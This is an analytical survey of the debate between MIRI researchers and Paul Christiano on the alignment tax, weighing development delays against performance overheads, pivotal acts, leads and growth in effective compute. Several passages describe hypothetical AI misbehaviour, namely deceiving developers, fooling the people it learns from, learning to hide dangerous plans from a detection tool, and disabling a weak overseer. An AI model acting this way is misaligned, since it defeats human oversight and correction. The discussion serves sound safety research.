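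The performance costs mostly come after the AI exists. A system that waits for human approval is slower to use, but it doesn't necessarily take longer to build. This slowness supports Yudkowsky's proposition only when the company uses the AI to help finish building the AI. It matters more in a race to carry out a particular task, because the careful company has to finish both the AI and the task before a careless rival arrives.

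Yudkowsky did not think his conclusion depended on these particular precautions. He expected anyone with a concrete plan for aligning an AGI to have their own list, and one important item on it to take 500% more work than planned. That is a reasonable prediction about engineering, but a list of precautions without durations can't show that the total is 50% rather than 10%.

### Why a limited AGI would be enough

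A project this slow can still succeed if it needs its AI to do only one thing. In its December fundraising announcement, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. It argued that people will need a stable period in which to decide what that future should be, so somebody first has to end the period in which AGI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with technology developed by an AGI that works on a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.

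Step 6 is therefore to build an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the dangerous period. MIRI researchers call an action that would end this period a *pivotal act*. Suppose an AGI worked out how to scan the brains of 50 researchers and run them on computers at 10,000 times normal speed. One day would give them about 27 years to work on alignment. This would remove most of the time pressure, though it would not by itself make the world safe. An AI that gives excellent driving directions is much safer to build, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AGI.

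According to *Minimality principle*, developers should have the first AGI carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs built soon afterwards from destroying the world. This means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if the plan's physical actions look more alarming than those of the alternatives. A slightly more powerful AI is also slightly more dangerous, so any capability the plan does not need adds risk without helping.

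In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities to a minimum. The system should still fail safely if it turns out to be much smarter than they intended. He was correcting some readers' impression that MIRI was recommending a weak AI as a substitute for careful alignment work. He also explained that the numbered steps describe how things might go well, and that MIRI was not itself planning to build an AGI.

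Limiting an AI to a narrow task may not make it easier to align. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. She thought that "undesirable side effects" is a very complex concept, while a given agent's goals might have a fairly short mathematical description. It might therefore be easier to build an AI that works out what people want and does it. Yudkowsky replied that people don't have neat goals for an AI to infer, and that a very intelligent AI could fool the people whose judgements it was learning from. He expected teaching an AI human values to be much harder than training it to accept correction.

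*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of direction to become safe, but objects to getting the whole change from a single act by one person, institution or AI. Many actors could instead bring it about together, and if they can, no single project needs to be so far ahead.

### The lead and the early choice of design

MIRI thought two things would explain a success at step 6. Step 7a is that a suitable project has a large enough technological lead to spend substantial time on safety. (MIRI's conditions for a suitable project also include secrecy, trustworthy command and enough resources.) Step 7b is that the developers understand how their system works as they build it. They should know which problem each part is solving and how the parts interact, and be able to account for all computation powerful enough to be dangerous. They should make only changes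 that preserve this understanding.

Step 7b is a strict design restriction. A developer who finds a change that doubles the AI's ability, but can't explain why it works, must leave it out. Christiano wanted competitive methods that would spare developers this kind of loss, whereas MIRI thought a project with a big enough lead could accept it.

Step 8 is to choose, from the beginning, designs that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect that developers could align most other designs later without "long, multi-year delays". In July 2017, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had listed possible sources of such delays, and he later published the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company that had built a very general learning system with modern methods. If the company were reckless, it could have the system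 repeatedly improving itself within a year.

The company tries to make the system safe. Engineers want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about certain subjects, but each thought is spread across many parts of the system, so they have to redesign it before they can attach the alarm. When they try to stop it from thinking about geopolitics, it stops thinking altogether, because it had been using imaginary geopolitical questions to manage its resources. They want it to ask people questions when it is unsure, but it asks far too many or far too few, so they have to retrain it.

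Soares expected many of these repairs to take months. If three of them take eight months each and engineers must do them one after another, the company loses two years. Engineers can hide a symptom much faster than they can remove its cause, but then the warnings may stop while the danger remains. A company that began with a design whose parts are separate and readable could avoid some of the repairs.

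These failures are invented, so they explain how a delay of several years could happen, but they aren't evidence that it would. Soares later worried that even this list made the problem look too tidy. He thought it more likely that developers would have an enormous mass of numbers and a crude tool that sometimes showed the AI planning to kill everyone. They wouldn't know how to fix the AI, and training it until the tool stopped showing such plans might only teach it to plan in ways the tool couldn't detect. In that case, extra months wouldn't help unless somebody discovered how to control the system.

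Soares and Yudkowsky concluded that a careful group needs to reach AGI more than a year before its rivals. In an online discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky said even a few projects working together could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". He thought the gap would be about three months if the leading company kept publishing its research until AGI was obviously close, because its rivals would already have almost all the ideas they needed.

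Under Yudkowsky's 2017 rule, a three-month lead covers the minimum delay only if the careless project would have taken six months or less. A two-year lead always covers it, because the minimum never exceeds two years. But by 2021 he no longer thought two years would be enough. Developers would first need what he called a miracle, an unexpected development that made alignment possible, and then time to use it.

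MIRI had hoped that its research would help developers make the early design choice in step 8. In the 2022 discussion under *Six Dimensions*, Bensinger wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed. Some of it had produced results, but too slowly for the time they thought was left before AGI.

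## Whether the two sides were arguing about different costs

Christiano wanted alignment to take a shrinking share of what developers spend, while MIRI wanted a careful project to finish before anyone built a catastrophic AGI. An alignment method can meet either condition without meeting the other, so the two sides could agree on every fact about a method and still disagree about whether it was good enough. Christiano would judge it mainly by its performance cost, and Yudkowsky mainly by its time cost. If this happened often, much of the debate was a misunderstanding. Some passages support that explanation, but in others both sides were clearly discussing the same cost and disagreed about it.

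### A late project and a limited one

Two hypothetical projects are both careful. The late project takes two years longer than a careless one would, but its aligned system can do everything the careless system could, using 1% more computing power. The limited project takes no longer than a careless one. Its system can carry out one pivotal act, but it does only half as much useful work as the careless system on the same computers, because its designers left out everything they couldn't explain.

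The late project passes Christiano's shrinking-share test if its successors need less than 1% extra, since nobody has to repeat the two years of research. The limited project fails because the system loses half of its computing power however large it becomes.

MIRI's verdict depends on how far ahead the careful developer starts, so the table gives the verdict for Yudkowsky's estimate of a three-month lead and for a much longer one.

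| Standard | Late project | Limited project |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's shrinking share | Passes: the extra cost starts at 1% and falls | Fails: half of the work is always lost |
| MIRI's, with a three-month lead | Fails: finishes 21 months after the careless project | Passes, if it can complete the act in three months |
| MIRI's, with a 30-month lead | Passes, if it can complete the act in six months | Passes, if it can complete the act in 30 months |

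Some real proposals resemble these two projects. In 2020 Kokotajlo guessed that methods for training the best available AI to have human values would be slow to develop, because they are hard to get right, but would sacrifice little performance. He judged that Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), could be ready fairly soon but would be weaker on cost and performance. In IDA, a person answers questions with an AI's help, developers train a new model to imitate the pair, and the person then works with the new model.

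Christiano appears to have replied that IDA was meant to compete on both cost and performance, with an overhead of perhaps 10%, although the best current version was not competitive. Whether it would be ready in time depended on how quickly researchers worked out how to do it. He therefore had a target for the performance cost but none for the time cost, as we would expect if the two sides were measuring different things.

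But the shrinking-share test is only part of Christiano's standard. He also wanted aligned AI to match the best AI anyone could build, and the careless developer will probably have something better by the time the late project finishes. A long enough delay is therefore also a performance cost, and it is generous to say that the late project passes.

### What they told each other in 2018

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of IDA, and Christiano added replies. The result, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, is the best direct test of the claim because it contains figures for both kinds of cost.

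Yudkowsky explained part of the time cost with what he called the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that it does, and can train an AI to write programs that pass the check. It is much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. A careless team can train on the easy check straight away, but a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. Yudkowsky thought this and the other difficulties of alignment could very plausibly add up to "an extra two years of development".

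Christiano replied with two ways to attack the problem. A smarter AI could inspect a weaker one's reasoning to find harmful side effects, and researchers could look for the situations where an AI was most likely to behave badly. He thought both were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. He did not respond to the estimate of two years, so on this point they do seem to have talked past each other.

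Yudkowsky and Christiano answered each other directly on performance. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version of the scheme in which developers would train a million AIs to predict what a person would do, then compare their predictions to catch the dishonest ones. He objected that this would make the system a million times slower, and said he could accept a slowdown closer to 20 to 1. Christiano agreed that a million was hopeless and added that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

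Yudkowsky was willing to consider a slowdown of 20 to 1, which is a tax of 1,900% in Leike's units. Christiano already thought a tenfold slowdown, a tax of 900%, was almost hopeless, and the goal for IDA was 10%. This difference fits the idea that Yudkowsky cared less about performance, since a system that has to do only one thing can be inefficient and still do its job.

However, Yudkowsky rejected the million-fold slowdown because he thought no project could get that far ahead of its competitors. He thought of a lead partly as an advantage in computing power, which an inefficient method would use up, so performance mattered to him for the same reason that time did.

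Christiano noticed the difference in standards. In a separate online discussion of MIRI's research, he said that MIRI's designs did not need to be fully competitive, only close enough to give one project a decisive advantage. He preferred to compete with unaligned AI rather than count on one project taking control, but said that his approach didn't strictly require this. He also pointed out that a fair comparison of the two approaches should look at how hard it is to reach the *same* goal with each.

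### Both sides cared about time

Yudkowsky published his page on development time on 22 February 2017, the same month Christiano proposed his criteria. Yudkowsky was addressing readers who disputed the delay itself, so a difference in what people measured can't explain that argument. He didn't name those readers, though, and the page is not evidence that Christiano was among them.

Kokotajlo's reading of prosaic alignment as an argument about dates is better evidence about Christiano's position, and Christiano's 2016 essay supports it. Christiano warned there that if somebody built prosaic AGI tomorrow, people would be in danger until one of the existing alignment research programmes was finished, which might take a long and unpredictable time. He wanted researchers to start early so that less of the work would be left when AGI arrived. This is an argument about calendar time, which his definition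 of competitiveness left out.

Hubinger, who was at MIRI, used both standards in the same paper. His training competitiveness depends on whether a team that is ahead can keep its lead, which was MIRI's concern. His performance competitiveness requires a system to fill the economic roles for which people want AGI, which is much closer to Christiano's standard than to a single pivotal act. Christiano and Shah commented on the paper, and Bensinger helped prepare it for publication, so by 2020 people on both sides had read a text that distinguished the two costs.

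The later *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and several colleagues, replaced training competitiveness with *implementation competitiveness*, meaning how hard it is to carry out a proposal, and this definition doesn't mention a lead. It may just be a more convenient way to evaluate a technical method, but it shows that a researcher with a background at MIRI could define competitiveness without referring to a race.

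### The same restriction, with opposite verdicts

Disagreement over design restrictions is the clearest evidence against the claim that the two sides were arguing about different costs. Christiano counted design restrictions as a failure, and MIRI thought developers would probably fail without them. Each side knew what the other was proposing and thought the proposal was a mistake.

In the 2018 exchange, Christiano wrote that MIRI's theoretical research would mainly help developers who planned to avoid large-scale machine learning, which he called "a very serious handicap". He thought it was not obvious whether trying to beat Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning was more promising than trying to prove P ≠ NP, a famously difficult conjecture in computer science.

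A commenter replied that this exaggerated the restriction. Soares expected an aligned AGI to combine ordinary machine learning, used for narrow jobs, with components that looked quite different. Correcting the misunderstanding about how much MIRI wanted to give up would reduce the disagreement but not end it, because a developer who can use neural networks only for narrow jobs still loses whatever a general network could do.

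MIRI may also have expected a smaller performance loss than Christiano did. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's research recalled that Soares hoped for fundamental insights that would make AI better overall, and had compared them to Judea Pearl's work on representing cause and effect. With such insights, the understandable design would also have been the more capable one. The participant was not persuaded, and expected safety to reduce performance greatly for a long time, so that a developer could compete only by starting ahead. On this reasoning a developer needs a lead because the performance loss is large, so someone can hold the safe-lead view without treating delay as especially important.

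### How long would developers wait?

On 11 December 2022 Christiano discussed these questions over Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a company that works on alignment. Alfour was worried about a race in which developers neglected safety. Christiano asked whether he meant that they would invest too little or that they would refuse to slow down. Christiano himself expected 5–50% of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. He expected concern to cause 3–6 months of delay if the risks were significant but subtle, and 1–2 years in his median bad case.

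Alfour expected alignment to receive only 1–5% of investment, but he agreed with the forecasts of delay, largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were concerned and were ahead of their competitors. His main worry was that the money would not produce useful research. He also thought it was hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident. Christiano predicted that Alfour would not count much of the investment as real alignment work. Their percentages therefore differ partly because they disagreed about what to count.

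We can compare the delays with Yudkowsky's minimum, which is half the length of the careless project or two years, whichever is less.

| Delay that developers accept | Longest careless project for which it covers Yudkowsky's minimum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1 year |
| 1 year | 2 years |
| 2 years | Any length |

If the danger is subtle, Christiano's forecast covers the minimum only when a careless project would take a year or less. In his median bad case, the top of his range is just enough to cover it, however long the project. But by 2021 Yudkowsky no longer thought two years would be enough.

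Christiano was predicting how long worried developers would hold back, while Yudkowsky was estimating how much longer careful work takes. If all the leading developers hold back for a year, each can spend that year on alignment without needing a lead over the others. This works for as long as everyone able to build AGI takes part. Christiano thought a shared delay would be hard to extend beyond a year or two for institutional, political and social reasons.

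The length of the delay also depends on what evidence of danger developers can see. Christiano imagined an experiment in which a deliberately weak overseer supervises an AI. The overseer corrects the AI whenever it cheats, so the AI behaves well until a more capable version disables the overseer, with no earlier failed attempts. He thought that such results, together with tests showing that a real system had some chance of seizing power, would persuade the leading companies to slow down. Alfour expected people to reply that the experiment happened in a laboratory and that the product they had already released was safe.

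Christiano also worried that people might accept the evidence but not know how to fix the problem or measure the risk, so they would wait a little and then carry on. Alternatively, an AI might deceive its developers without any similar warning in the laboratory. Developers would then wait least when the danger was hardest to detect, and there is no reason to think alignment would take less time in that case.

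### If aligned AI were just as capable

In online comments about pivotal acts, Christiano said he wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI could, which would mean little or no performance cost. People could then hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He also wanted AI to help with alignment research, agreements between laboratories, and government.

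The limited project would do badly here. If its systems are half as effective and strength is proportional to the work they do, its side needs two-thirds of the world's computing power to match a coalition that has one-third. Christiano thought that researchers should aim for competitive AI in general, instead of telling a story in which one AI saves the world, for example by building nanotechnology. He suspected the real disagreement was that Yudkowsky didn't believe competitive alignment was possible.

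Bensinger disagreed with this diagnosis. He thought that even if developers could, five years after the invention of AGI, align systems as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die. Equal capability doesn't protect anyone if attacking is much easier than defending. For example, having an AI as good as the attacker's doesn't help much if the attacker needs to release only one engineered disease and the defender has to stop every outbreak.

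Christiano replied that five years was the wrong measure. He argued that if AI speeds up research and government as well as weapons, those five years might contain the equivalent of many thousands of years of thinking and acting, and states could use them to improve their defences and negotiate treaties. The two disagreed about how well the world would cope with powerful technology, not about what alignment costs, and they would still disagree if aligned AI were free and available on time.

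In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave further reasons for rejecting pivotal acts. Aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by improving alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow. He added that a laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers would be strong enough to impose a new world order, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was a more realistic way to get such restrictions.

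One participant in the discussion about pivotal acts argued that if slightly weaker AIs already do most of the world's work, they will have taken most of the easy opportunities, so a new AI will have to be competitive to do anything decisive. In that case, the limited project would fail MIRI's test as well as Christiano's. It passed MIRI's test above only because the example assumed that a half-capable system could still perform a pivotal act.

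### How fast AI improves itself

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends largely on *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano thought the world would probably go from feeling a large impact of AI to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months. But he expected AI to get gradually better at improving itself, by doing research much as people do.

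Christiano thought Yudkowsky expected extremely fast self-improvement to begin before AI could make superhuman contributions to other subjects, including alignment. He argued that AI able to double the pace of AI research could probably also speed up alignment research a great deal, so the careful project's two-year delay might shrink to one. The careless project would speed up too, so the careful one would still need a head start, though a shorter one. Christiano accepted that this doesn't solve the problem, because alignment might be as hard for AI as it is for people.

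They also disagreed about how much of the work researchers can do beforehand. Christiano agreed that developers have to succeed on their first attempt with an AI powerful enough to take over. But he accused Yudkowsky of often moving from this to the much stronger claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. If experiments on weaker systems are informative, researchers can do much of the work before the final race begins. Otherwise, nearly all of the delay comes at the end, when a lead is most valuable.

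A LessWrong reviewer of Christiano's essay suggested how AI progress might be gradual for years and then leave very little time. Christiano had modelled progress with the equation dx/dt = x², in which the growth rate equals the square of the current level, so growth is smooth but becomes infinite at a definite date. The reviewer proposed taking the higher of two such curves, one for AI that helps with ordinary research and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself.

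For example, suppose that the ordinary curve is 20/(20 − *t*), where *t* is in years, and the self-improvement curve is 1/(12 − *t*). The second overtakes the first at about *t* = 11.6. Growth suddenly becomes 20 times as fast at that moment, though capability itself doesn't jump. The time left before the curve becomes infinite falls from about eight and a half years to five months. A developer who expected the first curve to continue would have thought there was time for a two-year delay. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that smooth progress in the past wouldn't rule out such a change, not that the change is likely.

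### Whether ordinary deep learning can be aligned

The most basic disagreement is about whether developers can align AI trained in roughly today's way. Yudkowsky compared training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the people it produced don't explicitly aim to have as many descendants as possible. They want hundreds of other things. He expected that training an AI intensively to do something would likewise produce a general intelligence with goals its developers hadn't chosen.

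In a comment under the 2018 exchange, Christiano replied that evolution made no attempt to prevent this. He said developers can train an AI on situations where the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different behaviour, and use what they learn about its reasoning to design harder tests. They can also supervise it with another AI that is nearly as intelligent. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison, and that breeders might well produce docile creatures of superhuman intelligence with quite basic methods.

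Christiano's objection is a good reason not to infer from evolution alone that alignment will fail. But nobody has bred a superhumanly intelligent animal, and he granted in his essay that breeding might stop working at a level far beyond present human abilities. Neither analogy gives a figure for the alignment tax.

This dispute explains most of the disagreement about design restrictions. If Christiano is right, a developer who gives up large-scale machine learning loses a great deal to avoid a problem that careful training could solve. If Yudkowsky is right, the late project's developers could not align their system without changing its design, even with another two years or 20 times the computing power. He later concluded that experiments on weak systems and theories on paper would both fail, and that people should stop and make themselves more intelligent before trying again. On that view,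 today's researchers could not complete either of the two imagined projects.

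## How one kind of cost turns into another

One objection to separating time costs from performance costs is that a late project is also a weaker one on any given date. A company six months behind its rival has the AI today that its rival had six months ago. Customers won't care whether it lost those months to a long safety review or to an inefficient alignment method. On this view, months of delay and percentage losses in performance measure the same cost in different units.

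The objection is partly right, because months can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. But the conversion rate depends on how fast AI is improving, and some costs can't be converted this way.

### From compute to months and back

The conversion between kinds of cost uses effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles even if the number of chips stays the same.

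Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *g* every year. A careful developer has the same computers and ideas as its careless rival, but its alignment method needs *k* times as much compute for the same result. (For a 10% overhead, *k* is 1.1.) The careful developer reaches the rival's present level once growth has made up the factor *k*. This takes *d* years, where *g*^*d* = *k*, so

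*d* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

In the other direction, a delay of *d* years is equivalent to dividing the developer's effective compute by *g*^*d*.

If *g* is 10, a 10% overhead is equivalent to a delay of about 15 days, and a doubling to 3.6 months. A six-month delay is equivalent to a factor of about 3.2. If *g* is 100, the 10% overhead is equivalent to a delay of only about 8 days and the doubling to 1.8 months, but the six-month delay is equivalent to a factor of 10. When progress is faster, a given overhead therefore causes less delay, but a given delay means a greater loss of capability.

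How much delay a given overhead causes depends on how fast effective compute grows, so the two sides would have a reason to emphasise different costs even if they understood each other perfectly. If effective compute only doubled every year, a 10% overhead would set a project back 50 days, and a six-month delay would reduce its effective compute by a factor of only 1.4. Christiano expected AI to improve itself gradually, so percentage overheads should have worried him more than they worried Yudkowsky, who expected extremely fast self-improvement and had more reason to worry about delays of months.

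The formula also shows that the late project from the previous section is much further behind than the limited project. At *g* = 10, the limited project's loss of half its computing power is equivalent to a delay of 3.6 months, while the late project's two-year delay is equivalent to a 100-fold loss of computing power. The 20-to-1 slowdown that Yudkowsky was willing to consider in 2018 is equivalent to a delay of about 16 months, less than the two years he thought alignment might add.

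Christiano thought a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless, yet he expected worried developers to accept one to two years of delay, which at *g* = 10 is equivalent to a factor of 10 to 100. These views are consistent because he expected developers to wait together, whereas an inefficient method handicaps only those who use it. The formula doesn't account for whether competitors bear the same cost.

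### A ban that slows growth

A constant overhead causes a constant delay. A design restriction can be worse, because the forbidden design might have been one that kept improving.

Suppose that a ban reduces a developer's annual growth factor from *g* to *h*. After *t* years its effective compute has grown by *h*^*t*. Its rival reached that level after only *t* ln *h* / ln *g* years, so the developer's lag is

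*t*(1 − ln *h* / ln *g*).

With *g* = 10 and *h* = 8, a developer who measured the ban's effect in its first month would find almost nothing, but the lag grows to 35 days after one year, 3.5 months after three and nearly a year after ten. After three years, the rival has almost twice as much effective compute (1.25³, or 1.95 times).

Something similar happened with two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the Transformer, on which modern models are based. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated a gap of about 77 times at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

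They also estimated that, with training compute growing 4.1 times a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year. A developer who had given up Transformers would have *h* = 4.1 against a rival's *g* of about 6.7, and would fall another three months behind every year. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond what was tested, and developers had no safety reason to keep the LSTM. But the example shows that the cost of giving up a design can grow with scale.

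*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found the same pattern for a different kind of slowdown. It measures progress by the length of software task that an AI can complete, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. The paper then applies OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes one-month tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them with an 80% success rate arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time needed to reach them falls in the period of slow growth.

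### How fast effective compute is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published estimates of both parts of *g*. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Multiplying the two factors gives a *g* of about 50, and the ends of Ho's interval give 10 and 250. An older, widely used estimate of 3 for software progress gives a *g* of 15.

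| Annual growth in effective compute | Delay from a 10% overhead | Delay from a doubling | Equivalent of a six-month delay | Lag after three years if a ban cuts the growth factor by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 15 days | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 3.5 months |
| 15 times | 13 days | 3.1 months | 3.9 times | 3.0 months |
| 50 times | 9 days | 2.1 months | 7.1 times | 2.1 months |
| 250 times | 6 days | 1.5 months | 16 times | 1.5 months |

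The delays in the table change slowly with *g* because the formula uses its logarithm. Raising *g* from 10 to 250 cuts the delay caused by a doubling by a bit more than half. The capability cost of a six-month delay is more sensitive, and the same increase in *g* makes it five times as large.

Other estimates of *g* are mostly lower. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round down to 10 to be conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 5 for training compute and 2–6 for algorithms, which implies 10 to 30. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites software estimates of 3 and 3.5, and warns that figures for the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain.

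Training compute also hasn't grown steadily. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) predicted a return to the trend. In February 2026 Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In a year like that, software progress accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and *g* is closer to 10.

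We can roughly check the formula against the gap between American and Chinese AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as having about a tenth of the compute of the leading companies. With *g* = 50, the formula converts a tenfold difference in compute into 7.1 months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

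The match is probably too good. Ho thinks that developers with less compute can make up part of the gap by training on leading models' outputs. If this reduces a tenfold disadvantage to a threefold one, a seven-month lag implies a *g* between 6 and 7. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which implies a *g* of at most 10.

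The same post estimates that proposed American safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold lead to about 9.8. For any of these values of *g*, that overhead is equivalent to a delay of less than a week. But the people at AI companies who suggested the 1% figure for current bills said that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. At *g* = 50, a 1% overhead is equivalent to less than one day's delay, and a week's delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 8%. The estimate therefore makes sense only if the laws cause almost no delay. That is possible, since a company can often test one model while it trains the next, in which case the tests postpone a release without slowing down later models.

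### When the rate itself changes

The formula assumes that *g* is constant, but progress may speed up when AI does more of the research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the first half of that progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A three-month delay at the end would therefore amount to half of the total progress, compared with a tenth at the average pace of the first 15 months.

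Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate like this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated AI research with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of the runs. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and it is also one of the main uncertainties in *g*.

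A different rate applies to overhead that recurs whenever someone uses the AI. Leike measured a performance tax by the extra compute a model uses to answer questions, so the relevant rate is how fast answering questions gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least 4 a year, and cite evidence that prices have fallen by a factor of up to 13 a year. A safety method that doubles running costs would therefore delay customers by three to six months, longer than the two months in the table for *g* = 50.

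### Costs that more compute cannot make up

Sometimes no amount of compute restores the capability a developer has lost. In 2021 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes proposed asking of any safety measure whether an unsafe AI could think of and carry out plans that a safe one couldn't, even if the safe one had extra time, money and compute. He suggested asking this before asking how large the tax is. If the answer is yes, the tax is infinite, and the formula gives an infinite delay.

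Byrnes would discard a proposal only if it had an infinite tax and the safe AI would be unable to do superhuman research on AI safety. If the AI could do that research, its developers could use it to find a better method, and the missing abilities might matter only for a while.

He was replying to people who dismissed a safety proposal as soon as they noticed it made AI less capable. He argued that some such trade-off is unavoidable, and compared it to a dial with "safer" at one end and "more capable" at the other. For example, a company can let its AI act without waiting for people to understand its plans, or give it money and unrestricted internet access. Either will make the AI more useful but an accident more dangerous. An AI that follows laws and customs very cautiously will also miss some good but unusual actions.

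Testing beyond what a careless company would do anyway is also a trade-off, because the staff and computers could have been working on the next model. Byrnes's argument shows that a tax of zero is unlikely, but not that the tax is large. The dial might have a setting that removes most of the danger while reducing performance by only 1%.

A commenter objected to Byrnes's view that a lower tax is always better. The commenter argued that governments need a dial whose setting they can check, so that they can punish anyone who turns it the wrong way. Byrnes agreed that this would help, but replied that more people comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one, however good the enforcement. He also thought perfect enforcement was unlikely with billions of graphics chips scattered around the world.

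Conversion also fails when money can't speed up the safety work. Suppose a careful developer has ten times as much compute as its rival. At *g* = 10 this gives it a one-year lead, so it could build AGI in one year and its rival in two. If the alignment research will take three years, the developer can't use its lead. Even a thousand times as much compute would only let it build AGI sooner, still without knowing how to align it.

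In practice, spending more money usually saves a little time. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling the compute for AI research only doubles its pace. If the same were true of safety research, finishing a six-month job in three months would take four times as much compute, and finishing it in one would take 36 times as much. Some of the work would be duplicated, as in Tadepalli's model, and some steps have to wait for others. Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

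### A tax that depends on how capable the AI is

So far *k* has been a single number for each method, but a method's alignment tax might be very small for today's AI and large for the next generation. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) replaces the single number with a curve that gives, for each level of capability, the investment in safety that people need to avoid disaster, as a fraction of what they have invested in capability.

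The shape of the curve depends on the kind of problem. Error-correcting codes solved noisy signals, and engineers can keep using them with little overhead. New problems keep arising in computer security, because every advance in computing gives attackers something else to attack. Most technologies probably involve both kinds of problem. Cotton-Barratt expected the tax to start low, because weak technology isn't dangerous, then rise to a peak while people work out how to make the technology safe, and finally settle at the level needed to apply what they have learned.

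He guessed that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts, with the long-run level last. This ranking is almost the reverse of Christiano's shrinking-share test, which is only about the long run.

For example, suppose that the required tax is 5% now, 300% at the peak and 2% in the long run, and that safety spending comes out of the capability budget. At the peak, a careful company spends three dollars on safety for every dollar on capability, so *k* is 4. At *g* = 50, the delay is about five days now, a little over four months at the peak, and two days in the long run. A company with a three-month lead would therefore fall behind at the peak, but stay ahead now and in the long run.

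In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt tentatively placed the peak of the safety tax at mild to moderate superintelligence. He thought that AI about as smart as people would find it hard to take over, since it would need its own base of power or would have to hide inside a company that was looking for it. He expected that by the time AI was strongly superintelligent, slightly weaker AI would have worked out most of the theory of alignment. In between, AI might automate capability research well before safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety.

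Cotton-Barratt also thought that good safety research might need some skill at philosophy, which strongly superintelligent AI would probably have. But one commenter gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligent AI, even if it was trying to do what people wanted, would be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe, unless its developers worked hard on this. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment research needs only the weaker ability to reason well about factual questions that nobody can test yet. He thought developers could train for that using questions whose answers they already knew.

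If he is right about the peak, the alignment tax will be highest at about the time when AI research is likely to be speeding up. A company that could handle the safety work by using more compute might then lose only days, even if it needed several times as much compute. But if part of the work still took people three months, its rivals could make more progress in those months than they had in the previous year.

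## How much capability alignment training costs

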